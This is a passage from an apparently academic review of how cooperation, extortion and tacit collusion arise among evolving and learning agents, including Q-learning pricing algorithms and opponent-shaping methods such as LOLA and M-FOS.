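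García and van Veelen prove that every equilibrium of the repeated game has such a path out of it. They simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents whose policies could become arbitrarily complicated, and average payoffs repeatedly rose to nearly the level of full cooperation and then fell. More sophisticated agents wouldn't stop these cycles, because the proof puts no limit on how complicated a policy can be. A new policy may still do very well against the policies researchers test it on. For instance, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a policy with a two-round memory that spreads through varied populations and makes them more cooperative.

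Mistakes can make a population more stable, whether it cooperates or defects. If every move might go wrong, every history sometimes occurs, so any difference between a mutant's policy and the established one has consequences. Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a policy without randomness can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Always-defect meets this condition. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that win-stay, lose-shift can meet it too, if mistakes are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost. The same paper finds no stable cooperative policy with a one-round memory when the players take turns.

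How much cooperation evolves also depends on which mutants appear. Most models assume that a policy is equally likely to mutate into any other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible assumptions and got less cooperation.

### Extortion and generosity

Selection doesn't necessarily favor the player that wins its matches. The clearest demonstration comes from a family of policies that Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. With one of these zero-determinant strategies, a player X can force its own long-run average score s_X and its co-player's score s_Y into a linear relation,

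αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

whatever the co-player does. One use is extortion, or taking the larger share of the gains from cooperation. In Press and Dyson's worked example, the extortioner moves as follows:

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
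| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals

1/26 × [(extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1)].

Over a long game the changes must average out to zero, because the chance of cooperating can't rise or fall for ever. The expression in square brackets must then average zero as well, so s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). The extortioner gains three times as much as its co-player over the 1 point that both would get from mutual defection. (This short proof is due to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Press and Dyson's own proof sets a determinant to zero, hence the name.)

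If the co-player always defects, both get 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the scores are 3.73 and 1.91. No other policy would earn the co-player more than 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated co-players that changed their policies in small steps to raise their own scores against an even greedier extortioner, and all of them ended up giving the extortioner its maximum. A co-player has a reason to refuse only if it thinks that refusing might make the extortioner change its policy. (Two learners may each try this on the other, which leads to a different outcome.)

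Extortion works on people too. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports experiments in which people cooperated with an extortionate computer player as often as with a generous one. The extortionate players scored significantly more than the generous ones, and half of them scored more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

The computer players in those experiments never met each other. In a single population, a successful extortioner soon meets other extortioners. Each then insists on three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so both get 1.

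Stewart and Plotkin studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss instead of claiming the larger share of the gain. One example always cooperates after its co-player cooperated, cooperates with probability 1/8 after its co-player exploited it, and with probability 1/4 after both defected. Its score then falls short of 3 by twice as much as its co-player's does. When it meets the extortioner from the example above, the two linear relations together determine both scores. The average payoffs per round for the policy in each row are:

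| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.2 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.2 and the generous player earns 1.4. But a generous player earns more against either type of opponent than an extortioner would, so generosity spreads in a large population from any starting share. In a mixed population of two, the extortioner earns more because the two agents play only each other. With these payoffs, generous players earn more on average in every mixed population of more than four.

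Hilbe and colleagues found the same dependence on population size in simulations with all memory-one strategies, where extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortion moved to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, the population spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as it would have by chance. But in a population of 100, some other policy can exploit a generous strategy unless the co-player bears at least 51% as much loss as the generous player does. The policy in the table, at 50%, is slightly too generous by that standard.

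Hilbe and colleagues found that policies like win-stay, lose-shift dominate large populations, while Stewart and Plotkin constructed a policy that selection favors over win-stay, lose-shift. Both can be right, since a policy may be common for long periods and still have a weakness that few mutants exploit.

Extortioners can also help cooperation get started. They do as well as anyone in a population of defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance, and unlike defectors they sometimes return cooperation. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, a population of only always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift could stay stuck in defection for a long time. Adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat allowed it to escape defection, and win-stay, lose-shift then took over.

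Extortion lasts in two situations. One is when extortioners can recognise each other and behave differently among themselves, as Adami and Hintze found in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). The other is when two separate populations play each other and one evolves more slowly. Hilbe and colleagues modelled this with hosts and the microbes living inside them. The microbes adapted quickly to their hosts, so the slower hosts profited by holding out for more. In one simulation, the hosts ended up with over 90% of the gains.

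### AI agents that join an evolving population

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) examines what happens when AI agents replace some of the humans in an evolving population. In the public goods game, each member of a group of five can put 1 unit into a common pool. The total is multiplied by r and split equally among all five, including those who put in nothing. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and gets back r/5 of a unit from it, so the player loses by contributing unless r is at least 5. Yet all five gain if everyone contributes and r is above 1.

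The simulated population had 1,024 people and evolved over 10,000 generations. Each person had a probability of contributing, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring. AI agents replaced a share ρ of each person's four partners and followed one of three policies.

Under the first policy, the agents always cooperated. People received more, but they still contributed only when r was about 5 or higher. Each person got back r/5 times their own contribution whatever the agents did, so the agents' cooperation gave them no extra reason to contribute.

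When players could instead set how often the agents around them cooperated, they evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute, at no cost to the players. The threshold for the players' own cooperation again stayed the same.

The third policy was imitation. The agents cooperated with the same probability as the player they were grouped with. A contribution of 1 unit then brought in contributions from 4ρ agents on average, and the player's return rose from r/5 to r(1 + 4ρ)/5. Contributing pays if

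r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

With no agents, the threshold is 5. It falls to 2.5 if a quarter of the partners are imitators, to 1.67 if half are, and to 1 if all are, at which point the dilemma disappears. The simulations matched the formula closely.

Like tit-for-tat, imitation makes a player's payoff depend on how it treats others. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports that in a bargaining game, AI receivers pushed both human proposers and human receivers towards fairness, but AI proposers had no effect when selection was strong.

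But Hintze and Adami's imitators have an easier task than tit-for-tat. They copy a player's probability of cooperating without error and in the same round. In practice, an agent would have to know or predict that probability. The imitators also have no payoffs of their own and can't die out. A real agent that contributed 1 unit to get r/5 back would lose money for its owner, so owners would be tempted to switch imitation off. Hintze and Adami suggest that regulators might require imitation, and their model gives a good reason why they would need to.

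### When selection among AI systems would work this way

Selection among AI systems would resemble these models if people copied or bought the systems that earned most in dealings with other systems. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes such a process in a model of 512 users, who choose their AI assistants and the assistants' instructions by imitating users with better results. Reciprocity could spread in such a market even if no assistant reasoned about it, as long as assistants met the same co-players again and could recognise them.

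Much of today's selection doesn't depend on how models treat other agents. When a developer chooses between versions of a model by their scores on coding or mathematics tests, no other agent affects the score. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) shows the difference this makes by evolving the written principles that guided two rival groups of language-model agents. In a public goods game, where each group's payoff depended on the other's behavior, the groups adapted to each other and ended up with nearly equal scores. In settings that scored each group separately, competitive pressure appeared only after the experimenters started to select for the lead over the other group.

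Selecting agents for outscoring their counterparts is risky in a social dilemma. If a firm judges its negotiating agent by whether it got more than the other side, the firm is in effect selecting within a population of two, where extortioners beat generous players. If the firm instead judged the agent by its total earnings across all its deals, generous agents would have the advantage, as they do in a large population.

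The number of copies in use is also a poor guide to the size of the population. A million copies of three models have only three policies between them, and if one developer updates its model, a third of the population may change at once. Copies of one model would also meet each other often, which helps cooperation to start, but they might cooperate only among themselves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to succeed in the Moran process. Some evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other, and the strategies that best resisted invasion used one.

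Developers create new versions of AI systems deliberately, not by random mutation. They can test a policy against likely exploiters before releasing it and withdraw it if cooperation starts to fail, so they could in principle interrupt the cycles that blind selection produces. They could also search for exploitative policies far more efficiently than random mutation does. A large company that rarely changes its agent's policy, and whose customers' agents adapt quickly, would be in the position of the slow-evolving hosts.

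## Simple learners that end up cooperating: Q-learning and pricing algorithms

Airlines, online shops and petrol stations increasingly let software set their prices. In simulations where two competing sellers each use a program that learns by trial and error to raise its own profit, the programs often learn to keep prices high. This is unexpected if independent learners usually end up defecting, which here would mean undercutting each other until prices are low. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level although nobody told them to and they have no way to communicate. It is the best-known case of agents cooperating even though they treat their co-players as part of the environment.

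### One update at a time

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, in which the learner keeps its estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each move. In a prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, the table has four rows and two columns.

Suppose δ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1, and both players cooperated in the last round. The learner's estimates in this situation are 20 for cooperating and 22 for defecting.

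1. The learner chooses a move. Usually it takes the one with the higher estimate, here defection, but sometimes it picks at random in order to explore.
2. The co-player cooperates, so the learner receives 5.
3. The learner looks up the new situation, in which it alone has defected, and finds the highest estimate in that row, say 12.
4. It calculates what defecting now appears to be worth: 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8.
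5. It moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards this number, from 22 to 21.38.

If the same thing happens three more times, the estimate for defecting falls to 19.9, and the learner begins to cooperate in this situation.

Each round updates only one cell. Once the learner prefers to cooperate in a state, its estimate for defecting stays at 19.9 until it defects there again, even if the co-player has stopped retaliating. How much a Q-learner explores therefore strongly affects whether it learns that defecting earns a higher reward.

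### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learners sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. Each chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

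With only two of the possible prices, this market is a prisoner's dilemma. The demand formula in the experiment gives these profits per 100 potential customers, with the row seller's profit first:

| | Rival charges 1.78 | Rival charges 1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Charge 1.78** | 32.3, 32.3 | 16.2, 33.4 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 33.4, 16.2 | 22.3, 22.3 |

Each program's only input was the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 such pairs, so each program had a table of 3,375 cells to fill, one for each combination of a pair and a possible next price. The programs started with no information about demand. At first they chose prices at random, and the share of random choices then fell steadily. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, that share was 67% after 100,000 periods and below 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program's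 highest-rated price for any pair had changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration schedule they tried, and 85% in their main setting. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the start of training favors defection. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a rival that prices at random doesn't punish price cuts. Prices therefore fall towards the competitive level at first and rise only later.

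### Why economists call this collusion

Economists don't count high prices alone as collusion, because sellers may have failed to notice that cutting their prices would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joe Harrington, who says collusion requires "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives each seller a reason to keep its price high.

To look for one, they took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

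Two other results support the idea that the programs had learned to punish. After a small forced cut, both prices dropped even lower in the next period, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their earlier levels. Most of the collusion also disappeared when retaliation was impossible or came too late to matter. Programs with no memory of past prices ended up close to competition, and so did impatient ones. At δ = 0.35, the impatient programs had a profit gain of 16%, much of which could come from the coarse price grid.

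This cooperation harms buyers. Under the same demand formula, raising the price from the competitive level to 1.78, a 21% increase, raises the share of potential customers who buy nothing from 6% to 17%. Some of those who drop out would have paid more than the product costs to make, so losing those sales benefits no one. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between sellers, which these programs never make.

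### High prices without punishment

Learners that can't retaliate may also cooperate. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) works out exactly when two Q-learners with no memory do so. Each learner keeps only two estimates, one of each move's value, and updates an estimate only after making that move.

After a long spell of mutual defection, each learner estimates a payoff of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If both then happen to cooperate for a while through experimentation, their estimate for cooperating rises to 3. Their estimate for defecting stays at 1 because neither has defected recently. Both now prefer to cooperate, although either could get 5 by defecting. Their low estimate for defecting dates from when the co-player was defecting too.

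As experiments become rarer, the pair spends nearly all its time in whichever state is harder to leave. Both learners must try cooperating in the same round to leave mutual defection, while one learner's experiments can undermine mutual cooperation. Under the exploration rule that Calvano and colleagues used, a learner is equally likely to experiment however much reward it expects to lose by doing so. Two simultaneous experiments are then much rarer than one, so the learners always end up defecting.

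Another common rule, softmax, makes an experiment exponentially less likely the more it seems to cost. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. If the learning rate is high enough for one joint trial to change both learners' preferences, they end up cooperating when

2(P − S) < R − P.

The left side is the payoff the two learners together seem to lose by trying cooperation, and the right side is the payoff one learner seems to lose by trying defection. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 2, so either outcome is possible at learning rates of 1/3 or more. Below 1/3, the pair needs several joint trials and always ends up defecting. If the payoff for mutual defection were 0.9 instead of 1, the learners would end up cooperating at a learning rate of 0.3, for example.

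Neither the payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator nor δ appears in this condition, so the temptation that creates the dilemma has no effect on what these learners end up doing.

Dolgopolov's result is consistent with the proof that learners with no external regret must defect, because a memoryless Q-learner that keeps cooperating has a regret of 2 per round. Unlike exponential weights, a Q-learner learns only from the moves it makes. Frick describes work by John Asker and colleagues in which pricing programs update their estimate for every possible price in each period, using calculated profits for the prices they didn't charge. These programs learn much faster and typically end up at competitive prices.

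Asker and colleagues suggested that collusion might be a side effect of incomplete learning. In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that claim on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners trained in the same market. They switched off learning and exploration so they could examine each program's fixed policy. The original result held up. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price, and then both prices recovered. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

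They then matched programs from separate training runs. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.669 and the new pairs 0.134, a fall of 80%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-matched programs that could still learn, and the programs' profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and recovered only partly, after tens of thousands of further periods. A trained program has therefore learned to cooperate with its training partner rather than with sellers in general.

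Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also doubt that the price drops are punishments. They forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, and in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival's price still fell, just as it did after a cut. In 914 pairs, prices settled into the same pattern from all 225 possible situations, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance.

Neither finding rules out deterrence. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift would produce both findings, since they return to cooperation from every starting point and retaliate no matter which of them caused the disturbance. With suitable payoffs, their retaliation still makes defecting unprofitable. Re-matching doesn't settle the question either, because a threat can work within a pair even if it wouldn't deter any other program.

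The profit available from better deviations is stronger evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan for each program against its partner's frozen policy, and found that it would earn 17.5% more on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by changing its policy. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old policy lowers profit, but a seller that anticipated its partner's response and kept adjusting its own price would earn more. The programs never found such plans because they explored less over time and had little experience of situations they didn't usually reach.

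The programs also did badly against a seller that really punished undercutting. When they faced a grim-trigger seller that started with a high price, 77% of them undercut it within four periods, which set off permanently low prices.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who report that in about half of their runs both programs were giving best responses at the prices they had settled on, and that the average loss from imperfect responses was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this measure considers only one departure at a time. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's whole strategy, so the disagreement is unresolved. The length of training may explain some of it. The audit trained its main population for a fixed two million steps, and when it trained five pairs until their policies were stable,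 the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show whether longer training would reduce the gain further.

### When Q-learners do reciprocate

A Q-learner has trouble exploring a market thoroughly when its table has 3,375 cells. For the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, the table has only eight, so the learner can try every action in every state many times. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) trained Q-learners on versions of this game and compared them with people, including 240 participants in new laboratory sessions. A player got 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection, 12 for cooperating alone, and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation, depending on the version.

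The learners cooperated only where grim trigger was an equilibrium, but they almost never learned grim trigger. Among learners that remembered one round, the most common policies were always-defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and a policy that cooperates only after both players have defected. People rarely used the last two. In the new sessions, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83–95% of human play.

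Two players with the strange policy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If mutual cooperation gives each player 48, either could get 50 by defecting in a cooperative round, with no later penalty, because both will defect in the next round anyway. Kasberger and colleagues trace this pattern to the learners' initial estimates, which play a similar role in Bertrand and colleagues' proof about optimistic learners. If both learners' estimates of the value of defection fall and they switch to cooperation at about the same time, each gets 48, which reinforces the pattern. Exploration then ends before either finds the better reply.

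More exploration should remove cooperation of this kind and leave cooperation that rests on retaliation. Kasberger and colleagues varied how often random exploration alone would visit each cell, from 4 times to 1,000. In the games most favorable to cooperation, win-stay, lose-shift became more common as exploration increased and was the most common policy at 100 visits or more. The strange policy became rarer at high levels of exploration. The effect on the cooperation rate was mixed. With a payoff of 40 for mutual cooperation and one round of memory, going from 20 visits to 1,000 raised the rate by 29 percentage points at δ = 0.95 but lowered it from about 40% to 20% at δ = 0.9.

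Meylahn and Schäfer, whose learners never stop exploring, offer a rule for predicting which policies will take up most of the learners' time. A learner abandons a policy when random swings reverse the order of two of its estimates, and this is most likely in the situation where the estimates are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under always-defect. If T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and ε the exploration rate, they predict that cooperation will dominate when

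δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right side is at least 1.5, so defection should dominate no matter how patient the learners are. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.67 with almost no exploration and 0.85 with an exploration rate of 10%.

They tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Cooperation among Q-learners therefore doesn't depend on exploration dying out. With some payoffs, a policy that punishes defection is more stable than defection, even when both players keep exploring.

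Q-learning can also produce a reciprocating seller if the market is simple enough. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a program trained in a market with prices from 0 to 5. The program charges the monopoly price of 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. This is win-stay, lose-shift again. A rival that knows the policy can't gain by undercutting it if δ is at least 2/3, and the experiment used 0.95.

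In the laboratory, 100 people set prices themselves, 100 could hand their pricing over to the program for a whole game, and 100 received its advice but could override it. By the fifth and last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it. People overrode its advice and undercut its prices, and many stopped using it. The program would retaliate, but this deterred only rivals that took retaliation into account.

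### Faster learners and German petrol stations

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment took about a million periods to stabilize, which is over a century if prices change once an hour. Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks estimate the value of each price and choose which to charge. With this method, each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes.

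They were much less reliable at this. The average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%, which is less than two sellers would get by setting prices at random within the permitted range. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested, although a profitable cut typically gained a few hundredths of a percent. When a cut was unprofitable, the rival retaliated and prices then gradually recovered.

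Frick also mentions that another method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods. But the programs it trained charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival that noticed could have undercut them without retaliation.

Sellers would presumably choose their software carefully. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated every pairing of Q-learners from 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required the designers to choose their settings jointly. Dolgopolov concludes, more worryingly, that a rational designer would choose the highest learning rate, which makes collusion more likely. However, his designers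 care only about the outcome once learning ends, while Carissimo and colleagues also count the profits lost during learning.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, whose study Frick summarises, found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When a station adopted one alone, its margin didn't change significantly. If the software had only predicted demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the increase probably came from how the algorithms affected each other.

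The rise in margins took a couple of years. Prices changed about once an hour, which gives about 17,500 periods, far fewer than Q-learners need to learn to collude from scratch. The stations' software must have learned in some other way or started with more knowledge. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing programs work, and we can't tell from the margins whether the programs punished price cuts or never tried cutting prices.

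### Reciprocity or missed opportunities

Q-learners that cooperate get around the argument for defection in two ways, each of which breaks a different premise.

With favorable payoffs and enough exploration, Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma often learn win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that defects against that policy loses more than it gains, so the premise that defection scores better is false. Dolgopolov's memoryless learners cooperate even though defection would score better in every round. They stop testing defection, so the premise that learning moves an agent towards whatever scores better is false for them.

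In Calvano and colleagues' market, prices seem to stay high partly because the pricing programs retaliate, which makes the obvious price cut unprofitable. If the audit is right, better-planned price cuts would be profitable, but the programs never discover them.

Better learning should end only one of the two kinds of cooperation. An agent that explored more widely, or calculated what its untried moves would have earned, would soon exploit a partner whose cooperation had lasted only because nobody had tested it. But it would have no reason to stop cooperating with a win-stay, lose-shift player when the payoffs make that policy an equilibrium.

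## Agents that take account of how others learn

Unlike an independent learner, a learning-aware agent takes into account how its retaliation affects what its co-player learns, so it has a reason to reciprocate before its co-player does.

### One learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind. Let x be the numbers that define the agent's policy and y those that define its co-player's. For memory-one strategies, x and y are each a list of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent's expected payoff is U₁(x, y) and the co-player's is U₂(x, y).

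A naive learner, as this literature calls an independent learner, changes x in the direction that raises U₁ while y stays the same. Its step is α ∂U₁/∂x, where α sets the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to take a step of this kind too:

Δy = η ∂U₂/∂y,

where η is the size of the co-player's steps. The agent then evaluates its own payoff after that step. If the step is small,

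U₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ U₁(x, y) + Δy · ∂U₁/∂y.

Since Δy depends on how the agent treats its co-player, it depends on x. Differentiating with respect to x gives the LOLA gradient:

∂U₁/∂x + η (∂²U₂/∂x∂y)(∂U₁/∂y).

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The second multiplies the effect of x on what the co-player learns next by the effect of the co-player's policy on the agent's payoff. Fixed-environment objectives drop this term. (Foerster and colleagues treat ∂U₁/∂y as constant when they differentiate, which leaves out one further term.)

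A simplified case shows how the second term leads to reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after its co-player cooperated and q after it defected, and both are 0.5 at first. The co-player cooperates half the time whatever happens. In a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the effects per unit of probability are:

| | Raising p | Raising q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's payoff per round, with the co-player's policy fixed | −0.75 | −0.75 |
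| Co-player's gain from cooperating more | +3 | −4 |
| LOLA gradient | −0.75 + 10.5η | −0.75 − 14η |

In the last row, the agent gains 3.5 points for each unit increase in its co-player's cooperation. A naive learner lowers p and q equally. A LOLA agent also takes into account that a higher p makes cooperation more attractive to the co-player and a higher q makes it less attractive. With η at 0.1, the gradients are +0.3 for p and −2.15 for q, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat by returning cooperation more often and forgiving less. If η is below 1/14, the agent lowers p as well, because the co-player's next step is too small to make up for the points the agent would lose by raising p.

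Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents from random starting policies. The payoffs were 0 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited, and δ was 0.96. The naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while the LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

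Both kinds of pair started from random policies and followed gradients, so the extra term accounts for the difference.

In a further comparison, Foerster and colleagues let the two rules meet. The average payoffs for the rule in each row were:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against both naive learners and LOLA agents. A naive learner also does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gets the larger share. Foerster and colleagues then tried an agent that anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one. Against a LOLA agent it averaged −1.17, which is worse than LOLA does against the same opponent.

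LOLA also worked in Coins, the game in which taking a coin of the other player's color makes that player lose 2 points. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of color.

### What LOLA takes for granted

A LOLA agent needs its co-player's policy, payoffs and learning rule to calculate the second term. A competing firm would be unlikely to share these. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the co-player's policy from its moves, and in Coins the share of own-color coins fell to about 60%. The calculation is also demanding for language models, which have billions of parameters, because the computation required grows with the square of that number.

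LOLA's assumption about its co-player is also false whenever two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt in turn. This can be disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first takes 1 point from the second. If both go straight, each loses 100. Going straight is a good way to teach a naive learner to swerve, so LOLA agents do it. When *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) paired two LOLA agents in this game, they averaged −85.96.

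Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether developers would choose an algorithm like LOLA. Developers who deploy learning agents are playing a game in which each developer's move is the choice of a learning algorithm. Cooperation is secure only if neither developer could gain by submitting a different algorithm, and Clifton and Riché point out that research on LOLA and its relatives hadn't shown that this condition holds. They propose an algorithm that maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare and punishes a co-player for a limited time if it stops doing the same. They prove that two such algorithms are in equilibrium under certain conditions, including that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed rule.

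### Many learning steps in one episode

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, looks much further than one step ahead by treating the whole course of the co-player's learning as a single long game. At each move, the agent chooses a policy for one complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two policies play, the co-player updates its policy by whatever rule it uses, and the agent chooses again. After 100 choices, a general-purpose search or reinforcement learning method adjusts how the agent chooses, using its total payoff as the reward. The agent needs no model of the co-player's learning rule, because it discovers by trial and error which policies lead the co-player to learn behavior that benefits the agent.

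This agent still treats the co-player's learning rule as fixed. As long as that rule stays the same, influencing the co-player is an ordinary single-agent problem.

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner, well above the −1 of mutual cooperation, while the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which never yields less than −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something close to extortion and plain defection. Because the learner improved only in small steps, it never caught up with these switches.

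M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, so Clifton and Riché were right to doubt that LOLA was secure. Lu and colleagues trained this version of M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. A version trained with a standard reinforcement learning method only tied with LOLA, at about −1 each.

When two M-FOS agents train together, neither has a fixed learning rule for the other to discover, and the result again depends on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began training with naive co-players and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The final pairs averaged −1.01 and played something close to tit-for-tat.

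*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) simplified this design. A single neural network makes every move and keeps its memory across a long series of games, so it can detect changes in its co-player from one game to the next.

Meulemans and colleagues also corrected how the agent gets credit for its moves. A learner usually updates its policy after a batch of parallel games. In a batch of 100, one cooperative move influences the update only a hundredth as much as it would if the learner updated after a single game. But the updated policy then plays all 100 of the next games, which makes up for the small influence. A training rule that ignores this gives too much weight to payoffs in the current game, where defection always looks better. When they trained the same network with their own rule and with the rule from M-FOS,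 their rule produced agents that cooperated with each other, while the M-FOS rule produced defectors. Lu and colleagues hadn't run into this problem in the prisoner's dilemma because they calculated payoffs exactly.

### From extortion to cooperation

Learning-aware agents are as selfish as naive ones, so it isn't obvious why they end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues found an explanation by studying a prisoner's dilemma with simple memory-one policies and exact gradients.

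A learning-aware agent that faces a naive learner learns to extort it, taking the larger share of the gains from cooperation. The naive learner goes along with this because it changes its behavior in whatever direction increases its own payoff, and even the smaller share is better than nothing. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiment, even agents that started by always defecting learned to extort.

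Two extortioners that play each other get no more than they would from mutual defection, but each rewards the other for cooperating. An extortioner that takes three quarters of the gain leaves its co-player a quarter of whatever the pair earns above 2 points a round. Mutual defection earns the pair exactly 2, and every other outcome earns more. So if one begins to cooperate while the other keeps its policy, the one that changed earns more. Both therefore learn to cooperate more, and their policies gradually stop being extortionate. Meulemans and colleagues observed this change when they took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other.

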